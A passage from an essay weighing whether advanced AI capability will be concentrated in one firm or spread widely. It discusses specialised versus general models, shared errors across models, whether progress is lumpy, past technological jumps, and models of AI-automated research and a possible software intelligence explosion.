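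Companies still have a strong economic reason to make smaller, cheaper models for narrow jobs, because a general model that can do a chief executive's work is needlessly expensive for translating a menu. In 2023, Drexler accepted that language models had weakened his case against a single broad system, though he thought not decisively. He noted that companies were still fitting these models to particular roles, and that general ability makes this easier. So specialised services may be as common as he expected, while the knowledge behind them comes from far fewer places.

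### General and specialised models on the same tasks

Specialised models are worth building mainly if they outperform general ones at some tasks, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested models on reasoning about real scientific experiments, including images of the evidence. The 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3 percent, while the four models specialised in science averaged 25.0 percent, and the best of those four reached 29.0 percent. However, four is a small sample, and some of the specialised models were older.

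A materials-science test had a different result. *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 330 problems about current research, each describing a real study and asking what it found. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best among the general-purpose models, with 53.7 percent. The researchers then gave further materials-science training to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much smaller model from Alibaba that anyone can download. Its score rose from 36.7 to 55.4 percent, statistically tied with GPT-6 Astra. The researchers used the benchmark to guide this training, so the score may overstate how well the method works. But the model also improved on other materials tests and did no worse on average on general ones.

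This model has 35 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them at a time. It sends each piece of text to a few of its specialised parts, much as the 2017 translation system did. Drexler was right that a broad system would divide its labour, but this model's specialised parts are all downloaded together as one system.

Specialised models also have a cost advantage in medicine. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* describes MedGemma, which Google made by adapting its general Gemma 3 models to medicine. MedGemma beat general models many times its size on medical images and lost only a little of its general ability. Its smallest version cost about a five-hundredth as much to run as the most expensive model in the comparison.

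Comparisons of AI tools for doctors conflict, perhaps because their questions came from different sources. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) mentions an evaluation in which three general models beat two specialised clinical tools. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), practising American doctors compared answers without knowing which system produced them, and the results contrasted with earlier work that favoured general tools. The earlier questions came from an organisation's ChatGPT account, while the new ones came from OpenEvidence, a specialised medical service that was one of the tools compared.

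A general model may also do better when its job is narrower. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models as agents, which use software tools to take actions. Most scored 10 to 30 percent lower in a general setting than in one set up for a single kind of task. The models were from 2025, and the newest ones may cope better with a wide choice of tools.

The specialised models that did well here both started as general ones. The materials team, from a university in Singapore, a company in Shanghai and several other institutions, did not have to pay for pretraining, because it built on a model that Alibaba had pretrained and released. Know-how from a laboratory or a hospital can therefore stay valuable, and its owners can use it to train a competitive model, but only while someone keeps releasing good base models or renting them out on terms that allow this kind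 of training.

### The argument for a society of minds

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three researchers with posts at Google, argue that how powerful a single model can become is the wrong question. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, which also appeared in *Science*, calls the picture of one mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They expect the next gains to come from large numbers of people and AI agents working together.

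Their main argument is that each earlier explosion of intelligence came from a new kind of group, not from a better individual brain. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let people build on what others knew without having to work it out again, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions keep more knowledge than any one official had. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy he was helping to run. In their view, language models are the next step because they learn from the record of all that cooperation.

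The history is less clear than they suggest. Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017 and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Yudkowsky would also reply that bigger brains came before language and bureaucracy and made them possible. And the way humans became more capable is weak evidence about machines whose individual ability developers can still raise directly.

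Evans and colleagues base their second argument on how reasoning models behave. They report that models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of thought before answering, produce something like a debate between several points of view that question and check one another. When the researchers strengthened this conversational style, accuracy on hard problems rose. Training made the behaviour more common even though it rewarded only correct answers.

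This is good evidence that a variety of viewpoints helps reasoning. It is weaker evidence that capability will be spread among many parties, because the whole debate happens inside one model. The same is true when an agent splits into copies, gives each a part of the problem and combines the results, which Evans and colleagues also describe. A company could run either process on its own computers without involving outsiders. Evans and colleagues respond with a proposal more than a prediction. They want governments to build AI systems that check those of companies and of other branches of government, because they think no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself.

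### When a team of agents beats one

If the next gains are social, teams of agents should often outperform single agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, comparing single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They tested 260 combinations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every arrangement the same total computing budget.

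| Kind of task | Best team, compared with one agent | Worst team, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Step-by-step planning | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to split among several agents. One can read a company's regulatory filings while another looks for news, and a coordinator can combine their findings. Planning is hard to split. In one task, set in a game similar to Minecraft, a single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe and moving the stone into place. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check supplies that every agent could already see, and a third to make the wall. The messages between them used up effort that the task needed.

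Adding agents tended to worsen results once a single agent could do more than about 45 percent of the tasks. The best models have improved a great deal since 2025, so teams of agents should now help less often on any fixed set of tasks. But people have also moved on to longer tasks with more separable parts, where teams may help more. The rule is also rough, since the formula that Kim and colleagues fitted explained only about 37 percent of the variation in results.

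An equal budget is the fair way to test whether teamwork itself helps, but teams are often used to save time. A company with plenty of chips may not mind if twenty agents do the work of five, as long as they finish sooner. But adding agents doesn't always help. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which gains levelled off or reversed as the number of agents grew, because the agents repeated one another's work and spent more on coordination. In medicine, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* reports that some agent systems were only modestly more accurate than a plain model, although they processed more than ten times as much text.

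One model can already hold much of what a chemist, an accountant and a lawyer know, so splitting it into specialists adds no knowledge. A team of copies can add parallel work and checking, but any further gain would require members who know different things.

### Different companies, the same mistakes

Models from rival companies might supply that difference. If three models each get one question in ten wrong, and their mistakes are independent, all three fail on one question in a thousand. If they always fail on the same questions, the second and third models add nothing.

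Real models are somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

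*ClinEdge* (2026), a more recent medical test, gave a similar result. Most of the seven AI systems tested chose the same wrong option on 9 of 11 multiple-choice cases. Its makers selected cases that leading systems find difficult, so the figure can't be generalised to ordinary practice.

AI models make more similar forecasting errors than people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The correlation among human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3. The OpenAI model was GPT-4o, which is now old, but the finding that more accurate models agree more gives no reason to expect newer models to differ more.

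Some of this agreement may not come from a shared defect, because good models can also agree on a "wrong" answer when a question has a tempting wrong option or its official answer is mistaken. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for tempting options and found that the 38 models they studied still failed together more than chance would predict. They also found a way to estimate which pairs are less likely to fail together. They compressed the text of two models together, as a computer does when it makes a zip file. If the combined file is hardly bigger than the file for one model alone, the two texts share many patterns. Pairs with the most distinct patterns had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. The relationship is modest, but it held on all ten benchmarks.

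Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calculated how much these shared failures limit combinations of models. Let *β* be the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Any scheme that picks one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by choosing a model for each question, can be right at most 1 − *β* of the time. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics, and all of them failed the same 17 of 330 problems, so *β* was 5.2 percent. An estimate based on how often pairs of models fail together had predicted about 2 percent. On programming tasks *β* was 7.9 percent, and on graduate-level science questions without answer options it was 12.7 percent.

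That still leaves room for gains, since other models correctly answer some questions that the best single model gets wrong. In one mixed test of 15 models, the best was right 92 percent of the time, and choosing the right model for each question would have raised that to 97 percent. But none of Chen's automatic methods for choosing a model reliably achieved any of this gain. One method had a language model choose based on descriptions of each model's strengths, and it sent every question to the same model.

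Similar mistakes across AI models have two opposite consequences for distributed growth. Models that make the same mistakes probably learned much the same things, so a rival that falls behind may not lack any rare knowledge. But the world also gets fewer independent attempts at a problem than the number of AI companies suggests. In Derex and Boyd's experiments, large groups did best when they were only partly connected and could pursue different approaches. Five companies whose models make the same mistakes provide less of that variety than five laboratories with different traditions.

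### Three senses of "distributed"

People who call AI distributed may mean that the computing runs in many places, that the knowledge lies in many places, or that many parties have control. A system can be distributed in one of these senses and not in the others.

Suppose one company's model reads scans in four thousand hospitals and runs in data centres on five continents. Each copy works on different patients, and a fire in one data centre would not stop the others. The computing is distributed, but the knowledge is not, because every copy has the same weights. If the model tends to miss a certain kind of fracture, it will do so in every hospital, and another copy asked for a second opinion will probably miss it too. Each copy can consult its hospital's records for some local knowledge, but the skill of reading scans is in the company's weights.

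Control is also concentrated, because the company can raise the price, change how the model behaves or withdraw it everywhere on the same day. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users objected, but only OpenAI could restore access, which it soon did for paying customers.

| Arrangement | Where the computing runs | Where the knowledge lies | Who has control |
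|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of copies of one company's model | Many places | One set of weights | One company |
| Thousands of copies of an open-weight model | Many places | One set of weights | Everyone who runs a copy |
| Leading models from several companies | Many places | Several sets of weights with many errors in common | A few companies |
| Many narrow systems that one company owns | Many places | Many systems | One company |
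| Many narrow systems with different owners | Many places | Many systems | Many owners |

Drexler's argument is mainly about the third column. Even if he is right that general ability can come from many narrow systems, one company could own them all and still advance faster than everyone else. The agents in the essay by Evans and colleagues could number in the trillions and still be controlled by a handful of firms. The objection from pretrained models is also about where the knowledge lies, and it does not by itself show that one company will win. Several companies could each build a general model, or one of them could give its model away.

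Users of an open-weight model control their own copy, but most of its knowledge still comes from the developer that pretrained it. A hospital that has downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever the developer decides, and can train them further on its own scans. But it can't pretrain the next version, so it will keep up only as long as somebody continues to release models close to the best.

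## Few large discoveries or many small ones

If the owner of the best general model improves it through many modest advances, rivals can find or copy most of them. But if the owner makes one enormous advance and keeps it secret, rivals may fall far behind. Hanson therefore argues that the main reason to expect local growth would be unusually lumpy progress in AI.

Suppose a year's progress consists of 100 equal steps, and each of two teams independently has a 50% chance of finding each step. The gap between them would rarely exceed 15 steps. If the same progress came as a single step, then half the time one team would have all of it and the other none.

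A large discovery concentrates capability only if it also stays secret. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer design, one of the field's largest single advances. Other companies could then use it, and OpenAI built the first chatbot with a mass audience on it.

### Evidence that most steps are small

Hanson relies mainly on research about innovation in general. On Overcoming Bias he writes that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, that most innovation grows out of detailed practice, and that abstract theory contributes little. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he gives the example of locomotives. The best one available has not improved perfectly smoothly since about 1800, but the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. He adds that a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works well,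 which spreads its effect over time.

A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias breaks down the progress of an AI program that won a long-standing challenge to beat the best human players at Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The program gained about 400 rating points over its last year. A couple of changes brought about 80 points each, a few brought 25 to 35, and many brought less. A team that missed the two best ideas would still have made more than half the gain.

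Hanson also expects growth to be smoother when it is spread across many products. One secret innovation can transform a firm's product but has little effect on a nation that makes thousands of products. Software that could do nearly all the mental work in an economy would be similarly broad, so he expects many teams to contribute to it and none to get very far ahead.

This smoothing works only if the products improve separately. A better way to train a general model can improve its programming, translation and chemistry all at once, so one company's product can have the breadth that Hanson associated with nations. His case then depends more on each step being small.

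### The citation test

In a 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposed a way to check whether AI depends on a few large advances more than other fields do. Larger advances should attract more citations, he argued, so a field that depends more on them should have its citations concentrated on fewer papers. Researchers had reported that this concentration is almost the same in every field, so an exception should be easy to spot. Hanson expected recent machine learning to look much like most fields in the past.

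*Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008) divides each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. The adjusted counts follow roughly the same lognormal curve in all 14 fields studied, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. With the measured variance of 1.3, the top 1 percent of papers get about 12 percent of all citations, and the top 10 percent get about 44 percent.

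Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, checked whether 184 fields share the same citation curve. If they did, about 10 percent of the papers in each field would belong to the most cited tenth overall. The share was below 9 percent or above 11 percent in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. The extremes were crystallography, at 7 percent, and research on paper and wood, at 14 percent. Much of the variation came from uncited papers, and without them only 23 of 176 fields fell outside the 9 to 11 percent range. A very lumpy field should therefore still stand out, but a moderately lumpy one might not. Fields also differ much more when researchers count only the first three years of citations, which makes recent work harder to test.

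*Science of science* (2022) reports that Radicchi and Castellano later brought nearly all fields onto one curve by replacing *c*/*c*<sub>0</sub> with (*c*/*a*)<sup>*α*</sup>, where *c* is a paper's citations, *c*<sub>0</sub> is the average for its field and year, and *a* and *α* are fitted to the data. This adjustment doesn't help with Hanson's test, because changing *α* changes the spread of citations, which is what he wants to compare.

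Nobody seems to have run the test on machine learning in the form Hanson proposed. The nearest evidence is slightly against him. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measures how unequally citations were spread among computer science papers each year, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all papers get the same number and close to 1 if a few get nearly all. The coefficient rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 after 2017, then fell slightly. If citations follow a lognormal distribution, that rise means the top 1 percent of papers went from receiving about 13 percent of citations to about 19 percent. Most citations still went to papers outside the top 1 percent. The study also covers all of computer science, not just machine learning, and compares the field only with its own past.

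Comparisons within AI are rougher. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that citations are concentrated on a few papers in computer vision and machine learning but spread more evenly in research on web search. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) finds that citations are more unequal among papers that use AI than among other papers in every discipline it examined, but it covers scientists who use AI, not people who improve it.

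Citations also reflect fashion. Lu and colleagues found that more than half of the moves computer scientists made between subfields were into AI, and they think big breakthroughs draw attention away from other ideas. A famous paper may collect thousands of citations because it is the usual starting point, even if most of the improvement comes from later refinements. Hanson noted that citations might depend only on how an advance ranks within its field, which would make all fields look alike however lumpy their progress was, but he thought this unlikely. A more serious problem now is that leading AI companies keep many of their methods secret. An unpublished method gets no citations, yet it is the kind most likely to give its owner a lasting lead.

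### The bomb and the Go program

A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias uses the atomic bomb to argue that small steps can add up to a very large one. The bomb combined many improvements, none of which produced a nuclear explosion alone. Once the Manhattan Project had put them together, the largest possible yield went from zero to about 22 kilotons of TNT.

Hanson accepts nuclear weapons as a case of one big innovation. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) suggests several reasons for the jump. A chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. Fission was also a newly discovered source of energy, far more concentrated than chemical energy, and the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 prices on the project. By the time physicists realised a bomb was possible, it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale. That last reason applies poorly to AI, because people have expected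 general machines for decades. But AI may well have thresholds, since a system that can do nine-tenths of a job may be worth little until it can do the rest.

A threshold makes a race hard to observe, because a country one step from a bomb has no more explosive power than a country that never started. But it does not lengthen the first country's lead, since a rival that already had the uranium and plants it needed when the first bomb went off could have followed much sooner than the Soviet Union did.

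Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero was better evidence of lumpiness. Google DeepMind announced the program in October 2017. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and reached a superhuman level in three days. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky pointed out that the program played better without the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. It was also simpler than earlier versions, with one neural network instead of two, and a single laboratory had built it without parts from a large market of suppliers. In about two years, computers had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than all of them. Yudkowsky had expected self-improvement to be the main source of such speed, but he concluded that progress could look explosive even without it.

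Hanson replied that one big earthquake should barely change anyone's estimate of how often big earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also pointed out that a Go program has a narrow range of abilities, like an ordinary software product, and that small teams often make large gains on narrow products.

The strength of one case as evidence for lumpy progress depends on how much more likely the case is in a lumpy field than in an ordinary one. Someone who gave lumpy progress a 20 percent chance should raise that to 43 percent after an event three times as likely in a lumpy field, and to 69 percent after a second such event. If the event is only 1.2 times as likely, seeing it once raises the estimate to 23 percent. Hanson and Yudkowsky were in effect disagreeing about this ratio, and a single program could not settle their disagreement.

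DeepMind soon lost its advantage. It published the method, and in May 2018 Facebook released a program based on it, along with the code. Facebook's program had won all its games against four leading Go professionals. Later language models learned from human writing, so discarding human knowledge was not a general method. But their designs are simple and work across many subjects, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

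### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts studied how common large jumps are in 38 measures of technological progress, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. For each new record, its researchers extended the earlier trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve, and worked out how many more years the trend would have taken to reach the same level. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of earlier progress, and robust if it clearly broke with the trend.

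AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* found at least one jump worth ten years or more in 20 of the 38 trends. It found 88 such jumps in all, from 63 separate events. Ten of those events caused jumps that were both large and robust. The table shows eight of the ten, with sizes from AI Impacts. The other two were the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt and the George Washington Bridge in New York.

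| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | about 400 |
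| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by an object | 227 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature for superconduction | 140 |

About a third of the trends (12 of 38) had a large robust jump. Grace calculates that on average these jumps account for about 14 percent of a trend's progress, so most of the progress came from smaller steps. She calls the one-third figure an upper bound because the group chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey of 50 technologies, found 12 with big jumps, of which perhaps 4 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

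Some of the jumps meant little in practice. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. Its 400-year jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years if one assumes that ship size was growing hyperbolically. Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same amount of destruction. Jumps were much more common in features like size than in measures closer to overall performance, which matters more for an economic lead.

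Transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can look like a jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liners averaged by 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But planes got faster for another 16 years before one could fly that far. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so the record for the crossing reflected all those years of improvement at once.

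AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend covered just two years of competition results. These two cases are too few to show that AI progress is always smooth. Grace noticed that in 14 of the 15 trends where the pace of progress changed sharply, at least one of the changes coincided with a jump. A jump may therefore signal faster progress to come, even if later steps are small.

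### Efficiency and test scores

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so a developer can reach the same ability with a sixth of the computing power. That average could come from fifty improvements of 3.6 percent each or from a single sixfold discovery. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the improvements behind GPT-4 as a large number of small ones, which fits Hanson's view. However, much of GPT-4's gain came from using far more computing power, and Altman's account covers only one model.

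At this pace, a three-month lead in algorithms multiplies efficiency by about 1.6, which a rival could match by spending 60 percent more on computing. AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress, so in such a fast-moving field its method would miss some very important ones. Nuclear weapons multiplied the energy per weight of explosive by more than 2,000, and a gain of that size in AI efficiency would count as a little over four years of progress. A secret method that made training a hundred times cheaper would count as about two and a half years, though it could give its owner an enormous lead.

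Test scores can jump much more sharply than efficiency. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a system must work out how unfamiliar environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent.

A model's score can rise a hundredfold without the model becoming a hundred times better at reasoning. Suppose a puzzle takes ten correct decisions in a row. A model that gets each decision right 60 percent of the time solves 0.6 percent of the puzzles. At 80 percent it solves 11 percent, and at 97 percent it solves 74 percent. From 60 to 97 percent, each decision becomes about 1.6 times as reliable, while the score grows more than a hundredfold. As with the transatlantic flight, the test does not register most of the early improvement.

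The score also depends on the setup, the software that presents the problem to the model and carries out its actions. GPT-6.2 Astra got its 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3 percent on the standard one, so the setup accounted for about 30 points.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, so the company with the perfect score was nine points behind a rival when both took the test in the same way. That gap is about one month of progress at the average pace since March. No leading model had reached 1 percent in March, so both companies made most of their gains within eight months, which looks more like a shared advance than a discovery that only one of them had. But both models are public, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones, so these scores would not show a large advance that one company was keeping to itself.

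## AI research done by AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use AI models, including some they have not released, to help develop the next ones. If better models do better research, each advance could bring the next one sooner, and a company could improve its models quickly without making a large discovery. Whether that happens depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find and on what AI research needs besides thinking.

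### Loops that did not run away

Ramez Naam's example of a self-improvement loop was Intel, whose chips helped to design the next ones but whose growth slowed as it got larger. In the passage that Vinding quotes, Naam describes such companies as superhuman intelligences that already improve themselves. Google's revenue, staff and server count were also growing by smaller percentages than before. Naam concludes that positive feedback usually meets negative feedback that slows it down.

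Revenue is a poor measure of this loop, because it depends on how many chips people want to buy. The chips themselves improved at a fairly steady percentage rate for decades, but that isn't an explosion either, so Naam's example still needs an explanation.

Drexler's *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, from AI Prospects, describes a loop across the whole field of AI, in which tools make research easier and the research then improves the tools. Researchers once had to work out by hand how each new neural network should adjust its weights during training. A program called Theano and its successors automated this, which opened the field to many more people. Other tools now write the low-level code that makes a new design run efficiently, or search for good training settings, often with a tenth of the computation needed to try every combination. None of these tools improves itself. Drexler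 expects a small gain from removing any one bottleneck in research, but a revolution if all of them are removed.

Theano was free, so its benefits spread widely. A company's unreleased model can write code, track experiments and read papers for that company alone.

### The condition for acceleration

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider software alone, meaning everything that improves AI except hardware. They imagine a fixed set of computers running one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings keep getting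 shorter, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling needs six papers and takes three months, and the third needs 18 papers and takes four and a half. Research gets harder faster than the workforce grows, so progress slows down.

A more general version of the model is

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>*R<sup>λ</sup>*

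where *A* is the efficiency of the software and *R* is research effort. *λ* measures how much extra researchers add. If *λ* is 0.5, it takes four times as many to double the pace, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If *β* is 1, the team adds the same amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of what already exists.

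The ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* measures the returns to research. When research effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency doubles *r* times for each doubling of effort.

If AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers, *R* grows in proportion to *A*. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>, so it increases with *A* only if *λ* is greater than *β*, that is, if *r* is above 1.

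With *β* = 1, each doubling takes 2<sup>1−*r*</sup> times as long as the one before. At *r* = 1.2, each takes about 13 percent less time, so if the first takes 30 days, the next three take 26, 23 and 20. At *r* = 0.7, each takes about 23 percent longer, so after the same 30-day start the next three take 37, 45 and 56 days. Even at *r* = 0.7, the software would be about 80 times as efficient after a year.

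Eth and Davidson calculate that at *r* = 0.7 each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, not 23 percent, because they set *λ* to 1 and let *β* vary. This changes the pace but leaves the threshold at *r* = 1.

If *r* stayed at 1.2, efficiency would become infinite in just under eight months. That is impossible, because a fixed set of chips can do only so much thinking, however good the software is. Near that limit, more research would find almost nothing, and *r* would fall to zero. Progress would fall behind the formula long before then, because the 26th doubling would have to take less than a day, and training a leading model takes about three months.

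David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, concludes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that a period of accelerating growth is no evidence that the acceleration will last. He cites a well-known 1960 paper that fitted a curve of this shape to world population, now a little over eight billion, and found that it would become infinite in 2026.

The model also suggests why Intel's growth never ran away. Suppose that people and machines share the research, so that *R* = *H*<sup>1−*s*</sup>*A<sup>s</sup>*, where *H* is human work and *s* is the weight of the machines' part. With a constant number of people, growth accelerates only if *s* × *r* is above 1. Eth and Davidson mention an earlier estimate by Davidson that each doubling of total spending on hardware research has halved the cost of computing about seven times, or about five times for AI chips, though both figures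 may be too high. At *r* = 5, growth would accelerate only if the machines' weight were more than a fifth. Intel's computers did enormous amounts of arithmetic, but people still had the ideas, ran the factories and decided what to build. Intel is therefore good evidence that growth doesn't run away when people do most of the important work, but weak evidence about what happens when machines do it.

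### What the returns to research might be

Researchers can estimate *r* before the loop closes by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collect such estimates from the research group Epoch AI, mostly for narrow areas of computing.

| Area | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning problems | 1.1 |
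| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

They give the most weight to image recognition, where *r* plausibly lies between 0.8 and 2.4. They also make a very rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. A typical algorithm became about 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year, which gives an *r* of about 4.

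These figures leave out gains from better instructions and tools for the finished model, which combine with better training. They also leave out new abilities, which may matter more than doing old tasks with less computing power. Eth and Davidson think each of these could double *r*, and they settle on a range of about 1 to 4. They then lower it to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and the model assumes a fixed amount. A later estimate by Davidson and a colleague has a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

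The corrections rest mostly on judgement, and they are larger than the gap between 1 and most of the estimates in the table. The number of researchers is also a crude measure of effort, since a field that becomes popular may attract many people who add little. The evidence fits a loop that accelerates for a while about as well as one that fizzles out. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the chance of acceleration from software alone at about 50 percent.

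### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad thinks people who expect an intelligence explosion need much better evidence. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish near the surface are caught first and the rest are deeper and more cautious. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. The research effort needed to keep computer chips improving at the same rate rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

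Ideas do get harder to find, but the model already includes that in *β*, and the chip example fits a high *r*. Over 43 years, research effort on chips rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Output therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort. If chips had been able to do all the research on chips, this rate of diminishing returns would not have stopped progress from accelerating. Returns to drug research are much lower, and nobody knows how long returns to AI software research will stay closer to those for chips than to those for drugs.

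His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Steps that do not get faster limit a research project just as they limit the wider economy, so a self-improving system has to keep speeding up whichever step has become the slowest.

Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to computing efficiency. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance.

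Forethought's figures partly support his view. Its researchers estimate, with very wide uncertainty, that software could become about 10<sup>12</sup> times as efficient before reaching physical limits. About five of those twelve factors of ten would come from matching the human brain's learning efficiency, and the other seven from exceeding it. But they think the full gain would amount to about four jumps in ability, each as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. So even an explosion in efficiency could amount to four generations of models in a year or so, which would still be extraordinarily fast progress.

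*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what models can do by enough to matter for safety.

### Experiments need computers

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, and many of the ideas fail. A million AI systems doing this research on the same shared computers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

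Eth and Davidson accept that this could lower *r* substantially, but they list several ways around it. With more efficient software, each experiment needs less computing power, so the same computers can run more of them. Researchers can also test an idea on a small model and work out how it would do on a large one. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Machine researchers with plenty of time could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear and choose the next one more carefully.

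More efficient training lets a laboratory run more useful experiments only if experiments of the old size stay informative. When training becomes ten times as efficient, the laboratory can run ten times as many experiments of that size. But if it uses the gain to build bigger models, and only tests on models of the new size are informative, it can run no more useful experiments than before.

A 2026 result from Anthropic suggests that small experiments can mislead. The company gave a group of its Claude models an open problem in AI safety: how a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between poor and ideal supervision. The Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the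 size the company sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which is not always possible in research.

Direct estimates of how well researchers can replace computing power conflict. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, extra research labour could easily make up for a shortage of computing power. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, extra labour could hardly make up for the shortage at all. It is hard to tell which result is right, because the data cover only four companies, and research labour and computing power grew together for most of the period.

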